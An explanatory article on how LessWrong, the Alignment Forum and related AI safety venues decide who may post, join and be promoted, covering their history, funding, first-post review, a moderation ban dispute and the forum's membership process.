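# Gatekeeping and curation in AI safety research communities

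## Where AI safety researchers publish and who runs the venues

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the field works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems, including ones that may one day outperform people at most tasks, to pursue the goals people intend. The large AI companies and some universities now employ safety researchers, but a good part of the field developed on a few web forums and in short training programmes that private donors fund. The people who run these forums and programmes make decisions that departments, journals and conference committees would make in an older science.

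Gatekeeping means deciding who may take part, whether by posting on a site, joining a group, entering a programme or receiving a grant. Curation means deciding which of the admitted contributions to put in front of readers. Moderation is the daily work of approving, rejecting, limiting or removing posts and users. Suppose a newcomer submits a post about detecting deception in language models to LessWrong, a public forum. A moderator acts as a gatekeeper by approving it. But the curators don't copy it to the Alignment Forum, the smaller sister site where specialists read. Although the post stays public, few of the researchers its author had in mind ever see it.

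### The forums and what surrounds them

LessWrong began in 2009 as a forum on rationality, the practice of reasoning well and avoiding known errors of judgement. Its early posts were largely by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. The site later declined, and in 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka relaunched it. That team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. LessWrong still carries essays on subjects as varied as obesity and shipping law, but AI is its biggest subject by a clear margin, according to Lightcone's late 2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

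For a while, specialists had a separate site, the Agent Foundations Forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, ran it for highly technical discussion, starting around 2015 according to the EA Forum's page on the subject. It was named after MIRI's own line of work, the mathematical theory of idealised reasoning agents. By 2018, according to Arnold's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, the site's design made it hard to maintain and made it harder to bring in new researchers, and the field had outgrown the site's scope. Arnold credited LessWrong with helping newcomers catch up, but thought alignment researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum".

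The Alignment Forum opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched fully on 29 October. The LessWrong team built it, with help from MIRI. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that it would replace the Agent Foundations Forum. The team imported the old forum's posts and redirected its web addresses.

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share one database and one set of accounts. Anything a member posts on the Alignment Forum appears on LessWrong automatically, but a LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it. The Alignment Forum is therefore a selection from LessWrong, made by a small group. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of 2021 lists 50 to 100 members, all of whom joined by invitation.

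The Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum, serves a neighbouring community of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs it, and it covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. Writers often use both LessWrong and the EA Forum. Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), for instance, appeared on LessWrong with a link to a copy on the EA Forum, which was holding a themed week on funding.

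Besides the forums, the field has fellowships, which are funded and mentored research programmes that last weeks or months and are a common way into the field. MATS is the best known. A handful of funders pay for much of this. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is funded mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Chen adds two newer sources, the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies, and suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI. If so, a crash in AI company valuations would shrink several of the field's funding sources at once.

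### Why the founders chose a forum

In a launch FAQ on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's developers said they wanted to coordinate many researchers at many organisations who disagreed about how to approach the alignment problem. They said that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they judged that an internet forum could deliver "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". According to the 2021 FAQ on the AI Alignment Forum, authors publish at once, readers rate the work by voting, and anybody can share it with a link.

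The claim that forums provide faster feedback is easy to accept. In its December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone Infrastructure quotes a donor who had worked on the same questions while studying philosophy. Academic papers took the donor about ten times as long to write, then years to appear and more years to draw replies from strangers, while a LessWrong post brought comments quickly. The claim that forum feedback is "more comprehensive" is harder to defend. A referee has agreed to read the whole paper, but forum readers have no such obligation, so a difficult post may get votes without being reviewed. The founders of the planned Alignment Journal accept that forums are quick but think they generally sacrifice quality certification and institutional legitimacy.

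OpenAI, DeepMind and Paul Christiano, then among the most influential alignment theorists, also already had blogs. The developers answered on LessWrong that no existing site could host a discussion among the 50 to 100 people they counted in the field, and that where discussion did happen, writers could not tell what their readers already knew. Specialists want to skip the basics, but newcomers need them, as well as somewhere to prove themselves. Habryka's team tried to serve both groups with the two linked sites, one for researchers who share a background and one where anybody could read the same posts and comment on them.

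The AI Alignment Forum's developers suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab was worth posting. They also asked the people they had invited to the beta how often they hoped to see different kinds of posts, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). The 34 who replied gave new theoretical work an average of 4.4, new machine-learning work 4.2, and ordinary forecasting of when advanced AI might arrive 2.2. Together they expected to write about one post and three comments a day. According to the forum's 2021 FAQ, several hundred people contributed roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments over the forum's first three years, or about two posts and eight comments a day.

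### Opening up a field that ran on private conversations

The Alignment Forum's founders had a second aim, more relevant to who gets into the field, which was to put its core ideas into written explanations and open discussion. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, learning alignment research from public writing in 2017 was nearly impossible for an outsider, or took more than 200 hours. The field depended on personal conversations with a few core researchers, mostly around MIRI and Christiano. People who did not know these researchers or live near them were at a severe disadvantage, even if no one had rejected them. The forum launched with new series of introductory posts, published at about one post a day, and Habryka advised would-be researchers to start by commenting on them.

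Lightcone thinks it largely succeeded. In an appeal for donations, it estimated that by 2020 an outsider needed 20 to 30 hours. In support, it quotes Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who wrote in 2020 that the forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

Particular posts are better evidence than the estimates. In 2018 Alex Zhu, an independent researcher, wrote a long FAQ on Christiano's research programme. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, said it was the first thing that made the whole programme clear, and called it a major factor in the decision to work on it. Yudkowsky could answer the FAQ in public, where everybody else could follow the exchange. Christiano published *What Failure Looks Like*, one of the field's most influential essays, only on the Alignment Forum and not on his own blog. Lightcone Infrastructure believes that most of the good alignment research on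 LessWrong appears nowhere else, and that most of it would have stayed unpublished without the forum. The first claim is plausible, but the second is a guess about what writers would have done otherwise. One critic whom Lightcone quotes in its later fundraiser guesses the opposite, that LessWrong draws posts away from independent blogs that would have carried them just as well.

Written introductions also become outdated. In a comment on the 2021 FAQ on the AI Alignment Forum, a reader describes finding it in late 2021 and taking its reading list literally. The reader found the first item, *Embedded Agency*, a confusing place to begin and did not realise that much else existed beyond the four series listed. A later commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, which was by then a major branch of the field. People who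 replied agreed that the section needed an update. This is one person's experience, but newcomers without contacts have little besides such lists to guide them.

People also enter the field by routes other than the forums. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 350 people whose work on global catastrophic risks it thought promising, and asked which influences had mattered most to them. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, came up about 125 times, university groups about 90, Yudkowsky's writing about 45, and the rest of LessWrong about 40. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who worked on the survey, regards it as good evidence that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum shaped careers in AI safety, but warns that it provides little evidence about harm because Open Philanthropy had invited people for whom things had gone well.

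### Size and traffic

LessWrong had 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views in 2025, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone called it the site's biggest year yet, with almost twice as many users as in previous years and around 65% more sessions and views. It thinks these Google Analytics figures overstate the increase by roughly a factor of two, according to a footnote, because many AI agents now browse the web and distort the data. That would leave growth of about a half in users and a third in views. Growth may have been lower still, since the same post reprints a rough estimate from a year earlier of 3 million users and 20 million views, which would mean views rose by only a tenth.

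Far fewer people take part than visit. In 2024, Lightcone estimated that there were between 3,000 and 30,000 active users by the standards social networks use. The range is wide because "active user" is a loose term.

New material grew faster than the readership. Submissions more than tripled in 2025, though much of the increase was machine-written text that broke the site's rules. Some of the growth came from Inkhaven, a residency that Lightcone hosted in November 2025. Its 41 writers had to publish every day, and they wrote 212 of that month's 748 posts.

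Lightcone Infrastructure reported that most measures of activity on LessWrong rose four- to fivefold between 2017 and 2024, with a peak in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT and an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*. Traffic then fell. Lightcone attributes part of the fall to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a leading donor to effective altruism, and believes the collapse hurt the EA Forum much more.

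Lightcone does not appear to have published a newer site-wide count by early December 2026. Similarweb (2026) estimated that LessWrong ranked 33,916th among the world's websites in April, with about three pages per visit. Some regular users doubt that traffic is the right measure. In *No comment*, a post from November, DirectedEvolution (2026) describes the site as declining and saturated with AI content, and suspects that its leading authors read and comment on one another's posts less than they used to. This hypothesis is based on one user's impressions, but it is compatible with all the traffic figures above.

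### Who owns the venues and who pays

Lightcone Infrastructure owns and runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. According to Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page, its staff worked under the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit known for workshops on reasoning, before Habryka set up a separate charity. On paper, an independent board with representatives of the major alignment organisations oversees major decisions about the Alignment Forum, according to the 2021 FAQ.

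The sites depend on donors. LessWrong costs more than $1 million a year, and Lightcone estimated in 2024 that advertisements would bring in about $40,000. In 2025 LessWrong and Lightcone's smaller projects used about $1.7 million in donations, while Lighthaven, the conference campus that Lightcone owns in Berkeley, came within $400,000 of covering its costs. MATS paid around $1.2 million to rent space there for five months, but has since planned to move to its own premises.

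Lightcone Infrastructure's finances are precarious. In December 2025 it warned that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for the following year. By June 2026 the donation page for its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, and in November it was still running LessWrong. Coefficient Giving, once a major backer, no longer funds it. Rose, who used to handle those grants, attributes this to a decision by Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, to leave the whole area. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still gives, but about half of the advisers who recommend its grants have had to recuse themselves from considering Lightcone's application, largely because they are friends with Lightcone's staff.

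The Centre for Effective Altruism, also a charity, pays for the EA Forum with the grants and donations it receives. It has moved closer to grantmaking too. Lightcone reported in late 2025 that the EA Infrastructure Fund, which had given Lightcone a grant that year, was becoming part of the Centre.

Lightcone's Habryka helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work. In 2026 Lightcone also opened a platform where donors can find projects and split the cost of funding them. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, Lightcone keeps 3% of each grant and another 2% goes to the evaluators who recommend projects. Lightcone finds some of these evaluators among people it knows from running its public sites.

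## Keeping out weak work without shutting out good newcomers

LessWrong's moderators used to let most newcomers in. If a first post was earnest and readable, they usually approved it, even when they thought it was bad, and then often voted it down themselves. This became harder to keep up in early 2023, when AI was in the news, search engines and other websites were sending people to LessWrong, and some long-time readers were posting for the first time because the subject felt urgent. That April, a moderator published an essay explaining how the team was deciding whom to turn away.

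The moderator treated the job as a classification problem, in which whoever judges a submission can mistakenly accept weak work or reject good work. Moderators can improve with practice, but at any given moment their ability to tell strong work from weak is limited, so they can only trade one kind of mistake for the other. A stricter moderator accepts less weak work but rejects more good work.

To say where the line should fall, the moderator sketched a rough scale of quality:

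- Level 7: work by the very best researchers
- Level 6: work by aspiring researchers and other seriously engaged people
- Level 5: something that seems new and interesting
- Level 4: nothing that a beginners' introduction would answer
- Level 3: nothing that seems badly wrong or confused
- Level 2: fairly well written, or at least earnest
- Level 1: written by a human
- Level 0: spam

Until then, LessWrong had accepted almost everything from Level 2 up. The moderator now expected to require a level between 2.5 and 4, and a higher one if the influx grew.

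The levels measure more than one quality, so the line is harder to draw than it looks. A specialist from another field might write something new and interesting (Level 5) that also repeats a beginner's misunderstanding (below Level 4). One reader objected that asking a basic question, not knowing the basics and criticising the basics all differ, and that criticism from someone who knows the standard answers is very valuable. The moderator strongly agreed.

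### When more newcomers justify a higher bar

The essay's main claim was that the right standard depends on how many newcomers arrive. A site with few newcomers can absorb some bad ones, but a site with ten times as many might have to risk wrongly rejecting many good ones. The claim seems plausible but needs an extra assumption, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 100 people submit first posts, 10 good and 90 bad. The moderators accept 80% of the good posts and 10% of the bad ones, so readers see 8 good posts and 9 bad ones. Then the number of bad posts rises to 900, while the good ones stay at 10. Under the old standard, readers would see 90 bad posts. To keep that number at 9, the moderators can accept only 1% of the bad posts.

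How many good posts a moderator loses by being stricter depends on how well they can tell good posts from bad ones. A common model treats the moderator's overall impression of each post as a score. The scores of bad posts follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the scores of good posts follow the same curve shifted upwards by d′ ("d-prime") standard deviations. The moderator accepts every post that scores above a cut-off. Suppose they accept 10% of bad posts and 80% of good ones. The cut-off is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average bad post and 0.84 below the average good post, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1. To accept only 1% of bad posts, the moderator must raise the cut-off to 2.33 standard deviations above the average bad post. That is 0.20 above the average good post, so only about 42% of good posts are accepted.

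| Submissions | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Good posts shown | Bad posts shown | Good posts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 90 bad | 80% | 10% | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 good, 900 bad, same bar | 80% | 10% | 8 | 90 | 2 |
| 10 good, 900 bad, higher bar | 42% | 1% | about 4 | 9 | about 6 |
| 100 good, 900 bad, same bar | 80% | 10% | 80 | 90 | 20 |

In the last row, good posts have increased in proportion to bad ones. Readers still find 8 good posts for every 9 bad, so the ratio gives the moderators no reason to raise the bar. If they raised it anyway to hold bad posts at 9, they would reject 58 good posts.

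Decision theory also implies that the best cut-off depends on the ratio of bad posts to good ones and on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, not on the total number of posts. The original cut-off is best if a wrong rejection does about 5.6 times as much harm as a wrong acceptance. If the moderators weigh the mistakes the same way but face 90 bad posts for each good one instead of 9, they should accept about 40% of the good posts and 0.9% of the bad, which is close to the third row of the table.

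More newcomers therefore justify a higher bar only if they are worse on average, or if the site can handle only a limited number of bad posts, regardless of how many good ones come with them. The April essay gave both reasons. When LessWrong was obscure, people tended to find it through neighbouring blogs or machine-learning research, and they were more likely to suit the site than people who came because AI had gone mainstream. Established users can also teach the site's habits to only so many newcomers at a time.

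The evidence for the first reason is thin. A moderator reported that spring that the team was rejecting about nine comments a day from new users, while two or three a day met the bar. These figures don't show that newcomers' comments were worse than the year before. The limit on capacity is easier to believe, since somebody has to read every submission, but it isn't fixed. Lightcone Infrastructure says it rebuilt its review tools in 2025 and cut the time moderators spend processing submissions by about 40%.

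### First-post review

At the start of April 2023, the LessWrong team announced a stricter policy in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023). New users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and users would need a little karma before they could vote. The team said many recent arrivals seemed to have come for the AI discussion and not for the site's standards of reasoning. It compared LessWrong to a university that has a place for undergraduates but doesn't admit everyone, and it compared a first post to an admissions essay.

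When a new user submits a first post or comment, a moderator reads it before anyone else can, then approves it, approves and downvotes it, or rejects it. A moderator who rejects it selects one or more standard reasons and can add a personal note. The author receives a longer explanation of each reason selected. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023), the reasons included beginner-level writing about AI, ignoring earlier discussion of the topic, muddled reasoning, an unclear introduction and needless offensiveness. The team has since added rules against machine-written text.

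The alternative is to publish everything and let readers vote. The moderators object that a post with a score of −20 has already wasted many people's time and still turns up in search results and lists of recent discussion. But a crowd of readers will catch some good posts that a hurried moderator misses, and LessWrong's moderators admit that they often disagree with one another. Review also takes time, so a newcomer's comment may appear after the conversation has ended.

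Some of the team's advice to newcomers could make good and bad posts easier to tell apart (a larger d′ in the model), which would reduce both kinds of mistake. Moderators want the main point within about three sentences, and they discourage fiction and long manifestos from people they don't yet know. A moderator suggested that people whose posts on AI weren't good enough should read for about 16 hours, spend four hours trying to answer one small question, and write up the result. The moderator thought this would be enough work for the team to judge whether the person was likely to contribute.

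The weakness of this approach is that it favours people who can present an idea in the expected way. In a mid-2025 snapshot, LessWrong's *Moderation Log* lists two posts as "difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". This reason does not imply that the posts are bad. Rejecting such posts may be a sensible use of limited time, but they probably include good work by people who write awkwardly or think in unfamiliar terms.

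Moderators also risk shutting out critics of the site's views. The LessWrong team acknowledged that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and that groupthink was a hazard. It said that it tried not to reject posts merely because it disagreed with them, and that newcomers could challenge common views if they addressed the reasons people held them. This rule is fair but hard to apply neutrally, because the moderator who decides whether the site has already answered an objection probably finds the existing answer convincing.

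### Rate limits and beginners' threads

A rate limit caps how often somebody can post or comment. In 2023 new users could write three comments a day and one post a week, and more as they gained karma. Moderators also began to rate-limit established users whose contributions they thought were lowering the site's quality. Before that, their main sanction was a temporary ban, which they rarely used because it felt so drastic.

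Rate limits reduce the harm from wrong acceptances, though they don't prevent them. If an unsuitable newcomer can post only once a week, moderators can admit more people they are unsure about, and so wrongly reject fewer. But limits also restrict some good contributors. The April essay raised the concern that some limits were "80% of a ban" without feeling that way to the moderators who imposed them. One proposed remedy was to allow ten comments a week instead of one a day, so that a person could at least finish a conversation.

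LessWrong has threads where anyone can ask basic questions about AI. The moderators had considered rejecting all beginner-level AI material but didn't want to shut beginners out completely. If a newcomer asks why people couldn't simply unplug a dangerous AI, a moderator can send the question to one of these threads. Misjudging a newcomer then does less harm, because the person can still take part there.

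This only helps if knowledgeable people read the threads. One reader of the rejected posts warned that when there are too many basic questions, they go unanswered or get answers only from other enthusiastic beginners. LessWrong had also tried a broader division before, with a strict section called Main and a looser one called Discussion. The April essay's author thought people had fallen into bad habits in using the two sections, and was not keen to try it again.

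### A public log of rejections

Readers can see the bad posts that moderators wrongly accept, but normally only the author and a moderator know about a wrong rejection. To make these mistakes easier to notice, the LessWrong team had built a public log of rejected posts and comments by early May 2023, usually with a reason attached to each. It announced the log in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. People who disagree with a decision can write to the moderators, raise it in the monthly open thread or publish a post about it.

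The log lets other people find wrong rejections and argue for reversing them. It doesn't make a moderator's first decision more accurate, except perhaps by encouraging care. It also causes some embarrassment for the people whose work it displays, and a reader of the April essay suggested hiding their names.

The moderators hoped that people would look through the rejected material and overwhelmingly agree that it didn't belong on LessWrong. At least one reader did, and reported more respect for the moderators. But such agreement is a weak test of whether good newcomers are getting in. In the stricter version of the example above, the moderators reject about 897 posts, of which about 6 are good. A reader who checked them all would agree with more than 99% of the rejections, even though the moderators had shut out 58% of the good newcomers. To measure the share of good newcomers shut out, somebody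 would have to count both the good posts that were rejected and the good posts that were accepted. LessWrong does not appear to have published such a count.

The mid-2025 snapshot gives some idea of what such a check would involve. Of the ten rejected posts it shows, moderators turned down seven for relying on a language model and one because they suspected it did. The other two were the posts they found hard to evaluate. None of the ten looks like an obvious loss from its opening lines.

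The rejected comments are more mixed. One commenter linked to materials from an AI safety course they said they had taught at Princeton two years earlier, offered to share the slides, and mentioned a similar course at Toronto. LessWrong shows no reason for the rejection. The comment may have been out of place in its thread, but if the description is accurate, LessWrong seems to have wrongly rejected someone the field would want. A harder case is a beekeeper who called an author's claims about bees badly informed. The beekeeper probably had relevant knowledge, but was hostile and gave few specifics.

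### Yudkowsky's case for strictness

When LessWrong's moderators call the site a "well-kept garden", they are borrowing from Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*. Yudkowsky argued roughly as follows:

1. People can join or leave an online community whenever they like, so it survives only while they enjoy it.
2. A foolish contributor lowers the level of discussion a little. One who is prolific, or just articulate enough that others feel obliged to reply, lowers it a lot.
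3. The members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave first. This lowers the level further and makes the community less attractive to good newcomers.
4. No single step seems bad enough to justify throwing anyone out, so a community that waits for an undeniable offence waits too long.
5. People hesitate because academia has taught them that censorship is wrong. But universities can afford open debate because fees and grades already keep disruptive people out or in check.
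6. Moderators doubt themselves far more often than they abuse their power, and anyone who dislikes a moderator can walk away.

Yudkowsky concluded that moderators should act before they are certain. He also thought readers should downvote poor comments without guilt, because he guessed that people who hesitate over a downvote are right about the comment at least nine times in ten.

The argument is that wrong acceptances compound, while wrong rejections mostly don't. The mechanism makes sense, but the evidence for it was Yudkowsky's memory of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and of later forums. In the discussion of *Discourse Norms*, a LessWrong post about moderators who bully, a younger writer instead recalled communities ruined by users who voted down anyone they disagreed with and by moderators who favoured their friends. Both accounts may be accurate, but we can't tell from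 them which failure is more common.

Wrong rejections can also lead to more wrong rejections, because if moderators turn away people who disagree with them, fewer people remain who would notice the next mistake. The guess about downvotes has the same flaw as the test of the rejection log. Voters could be right nine times in ten and still hide a large share of the few unusual comments that deserved attention.

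The case for giving forum moderators a free hand assumes that people can simply leave, and for AI safety this is its weakest premise. Someone who leaves a hobby forum can find another, but a researcher who leaves LessWrong or the Alignment Forum gives up an audience that other sites can't easily supply. The grantmaker Eli Rose, in a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure quotes, calls the two sites the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of subjects such as AI safety research agendas. *Discourse Norms* argues that moderators of a civic or public space need to meet a higher standard than others. LessWrong is privately run, but it serves partly as a public space for this field, so its moderators have a weaker claim to a free hand.

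### The ban of a long-standing critic

Gatekeeping can also exclude established members. Said Achmiz had used LessWrong since 2010 and had helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading it. Achmiz was known for asking authors to define their terms or give examples, and for continuing to ask when the answers seemed inadequate. On 22 August 2025, Habryka banned Achmiz for three years.

Habryka (2025), in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, gave several reasons for the ban. Habryka estimated that a satisfactory reply takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment, so a persistent critic can wear down almost any author, however good the author's work is. Habryka also thought that Achmiz's questions often implied that an author had done something wrong, though Achmiz denied making any such judgement. Authors couldn't safely ignore the questions,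 because readers might take silence as defeat. Achmiz had written in 2020 that an author who didn't answer simple requests for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant".

Moderators who judge one comment at a time can miss this kind of problem. Arnold, another moderator, explained why in 2023, in notes that Habryka reprinted. If moderators act only when behaviour reaches 3 out of 10 for badness, somebody who stays at 2.5 or 2.9 never triggers a response but can do a good deal of harm by commenting often.

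The team had tried milder measures. It warned Achmiz in the site's early years under Habryka, and later encouraged authors to use a feature that lets them ban people from commenting on their posts. In 2023, according to Arnold's *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads*, it temporarily banned both Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, an author Achmiz had clashed with, until each could reach an agreement with the moderators. Achmiz then spent three months under a limit of three comments per post per week. Habryka says Achmiz behaved better for a few months but then went back to attacking authors for using the ban feature.

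Achmiz disputed much of this account. Achmiz said that one of the warnings Habryka cited had not asked for anything specific, and challenged readers to count how many of the requests for examples had received an easy answer. If few had, the questions were probably exposing real gaps. Instead of a ban, Achmiz proposed a feature for ignoring particular users, sections with different standards of rigour, or explicit rules against certain kinds of comment.

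Habryka answered that the announcement did contain explicit rules. The rules make commenters partly responsible for what many readers take their comments to imply, and warn against winning arguments by outlasting everyone else. But Habryka also wants moderators to be able to police the "vibe" of comments without always explaining which words caused the problem. That would make it hard for commenters trying to follow the rules to know in advance what is allowed.

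The longest reply was *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, written in May 2026 by Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz and a prolific author on the site. Davis argued that authors already had a sufficient remedy because they could ban Achmiz from their own posts, as eight had done. He also checked Habryka's claim that Achmiz had discouraged prominent authors from using LessWrong. Habryka had named the blogger Scott Alexander, who had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Habryka had also named Jacob Falkovich, who had written in 2018 that his initially negative impression of Achmiz had become positive. Habryka said that Achmiz had come up in conversations with both of them, and that the ban would have gone ahead even if no prominent author had complained.

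Other complaints are better supported. Sabien had kept an essay off LessWrong specifically because of Achmiz. DirectedEvolution told the moderators that Achmiz was one of three users who made LessWrong worse for them, but didn't favour site-wide bans for making people uncomfortable. Arnold recalled complaints from seven well-established users outside the moderation team, one of whom blamed Achmiz for their decision to leave.

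These cases matter because a critic can also keep good work from being posted, and a post that its author never submits doesn't appear in any log. But few of the cases are public, and the author-level ban would have dealt with Sabien's complaint that there was no way at the time to keep Achmiz out of the discussion.

The demand on moderators' time is a stronger argument for the ban. Habryka reports spending around 100 hours on Achmiz in almost every year since 2018, and four of the resulting arguments were 32,000 to 64,000 words long. Achmiz replied that the moderators themselves had started most of the long threads and kept them going. Even so, one commenter on Davis's critique, who had had clearly positive experiences with Achmiz, supported the ban on these grounds. The commenter thought the moderators had looked hard for another arrangement and couldn't keep spending so much time on the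 existing one.

How much LessWrong lost by banning Said Achmiz depends on whether others can provide the same kind of criticism. According to Davis, a forum can't force people to get their arguments together without making some of them uncomfortable. A commenter on *Banning Said Achmiz* thought that people could be just as candid without being harsh, and that those who believed otherwise lacked the skill to do it. In 2026 another user reported getting less out of LessWrong than a year earlier and particularly missed the philosophical criticism, but wasn't sure how much of the change was due to the ban.

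Davis does not object to first-post review. In a footnote, Davis observes that established users don't write manifestos about the rejected newcomers, because nearly everyone agrees on keeping that material out. Newcomers also lack the protection of a record of past contributions. Habryka says that Achmiz's work on GreaterWrong and related sites raised the threshold for a ban very substantially.

Habryka made the final decision alone. He had considered appointing independent judges, but thought that good ones would be expensive and that panels tend to put in little effort because their members have no stake in the result. He preferred that one identifiable person answer for the decision and be open to changing his mind. Users who disagree can complain, leave, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him, but they have no other appeal. Habryka said users could write posts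 disagreeing with moderators' decisions. But when one user published a post asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away, Habryka removed it from public listings and turned it into a comment under the ban announcement, to avoid arguing the case again in post after post. Davis's 18,000-word critique later appeared on LessWrong as its own post.

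## Who may join the Alignment Forum and promote posts to it

LessWrong's moderators decide whether a newcomer's post appears in public, and a much smaller group decides whether it also goes on the Alignment Forum. The forum's members post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Everyone else posts on LessWrong and waits for somebody to promote the post. Since 2021, they have also been able to submit it to a review queue.

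Members can publish their own work on the forum without review and promote other people's work to it. The administrators set the bar for membership with promotion in mind. One of them described a member as more like a curator than an author, and pointed out that most people with posts on the forum weren't members. The nearest academic equivalent is a journal editor or someone on a conference committee.

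### Reading, commenting and promoting

People who argue about whether the Alignment Forum is "open" often mean different kinds of access. Anyone can read it. Users approved by LessWrong's moderators can comment on the LessWrong copy of a post, but their comments don't appear on the Alignment Forum unless someone promotes them. Only members can comment wherever they like on the Alignment Forum itself.

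People whose work has been promoted to the Alignment Forum have a status between non-member and member. They can reply to comments on that work there and begin to earn karma. A developer explained under the 2018 launch FAQ on LessWrong that these contributors can also vote from then on, and that their votes count towards the totals.

| | LessWrong user | Author of a promoted post | Member |
|---|---|---|---|
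| Read the Alignment Forum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment on the LessWrong copy of a post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the Alignment Forum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comment there without review | No | On their own post | Yes |
| Post there without review | No | No | Yes |
| Promote other people's work | No | No | Yes |

LessWrong displays Alignment Forum karma next to ordinary karma, so everyone can see who has it. When Arnold announced the beta in 2018, one user objected and asked the developers to at least "hide our lack of worth from us".

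Any member can move somebody else's comment to the Alignment Forum, and the software moves it automatically when a member replies to it there. Officially, members can promote posts just as freely, but an administrator once told a LessWrong user that only eight named people could move a non-member's post at the time, among them Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI and Rohin Shah. Other members could only suggest a post, and a single administrator usually handled the suggestions and had the final say.

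### Routes to membership

When the forum launched, Habryka said that if members often promoted someone's work and gave it a lot of karma, the software would recommend that person to the moderators for membership. The site also had a short application form, where regular LessWrong contributors and researchers in neighbouring fields could point to their best work.

The developers planned to let one researcher each at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley invite members. According to the launch FAQ on LessWrong, these researchers would know the field, and the researchers in their own organisations, much better than the site's designers did. That is a sensible reason to delegate the choice, but the arrangement also gives an advantage to people who work at those four organisations.

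By 2021 the administrators were advising would-be members to write a lot of good alignment material, post it on LessWrong and join the discussions there. People whose contributions were regularly promoted might then get an invitation. Working on alignment professionally was not enough, "even if you are doing really great work", according to the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ of that year. An invitation was likely only once several existing members were excited to see a person's work.

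A moderator gave a looser account to a new member who asked why they had been accepted. The moderator had gone through a batch of old applications before a writing day at MIRI's summer fellowship and approved three or four. The moderator said people could expect to get in by writing comments that earned promotion, by doing alignment work good enough that the moderator recognised their name, or by attending an event whose participants the team thought should be members. Two of these routes favour people who already have connections in the field.

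Outsiders had asked for more guidance before the dispute of 2021. *How does one get invited to the alignment forum?* accepted that moderators would use their judgement rather than fixed criteria, but said the form gave people too little idea of what moderators were looking for to work towards it.

### A researcher who applied three times

In August 2020, a doctoral student working on interpretability began writing a long review of the field, summarizing 70 papers. Owen Shen, already a member of the Alignment Forum, joined as co-author, and they finished in April 2021. The student had meanwhile been trying to become a member too, and described the attempt that year in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*.

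The student applied through the website twice in 2020, the second time with more detail about his research, and heard nothing. In December Shen contacted a moderator, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong for later promotion. Shen and the student declined, since Shen could post it directly on the Alignment Forum. A third application also went unanswered. Shen wrote again a week before they published, and the student first learned then that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the team chose to invite them.

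Shen posted the review. The site listed the student as a co-author but wouldn't let him reply to comments on the Alignment Forum, so Shen handled the comments and corrections, though the moderator had offered to promote any replies the student left on LessWrong. A week or two later, Shen asked whether the review had changed the team's mind. The moderator said it hadn't, and expected the student's posts to do just as well on LessWrong and mostly to reach the Alignment Forum anyway. Nobody on the team turned out to be responsible for admitting members. The moderator didn't want to decide alone and promised to ask the others, but soon reported being too busy for a few weeks and suggested trying someone else.

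The student complained that he had applied three times without a reply and had reached the team only because he knew someone who knew a moderator. He also complained that it had taken him about six months to find out how people become members.

He also worried that shutting out capable people would make the forum's discussions worse, and that AI researchers elsewhere, many of whom already distrusted the field, would trust it less if they learned how the forum worked. He thought LessWrong, a site about rationality, was a strange entrance to a technical field, and that using it as one tied the reputation of AI safety to LessWrong's. An administrator conceded this last risk, which the team had discussed at length with researchers before the launch and judged worth taking.

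The administrator apologised and said that the team didn't reply to applications but consulted them when planning a new round of invitations, so "information submission" would have been a better name for the form. The team usually answered questions within a day through a chat button on the site, but the student hadn't realised that the button opened a chat, and Shen had disabled it years before. Shen's messages had gone through Facebook Messenger, where the moderator treated them as a casual conversation between friends. The co-author couldn't reply because of a bug, which the administrator promised to fix that night.

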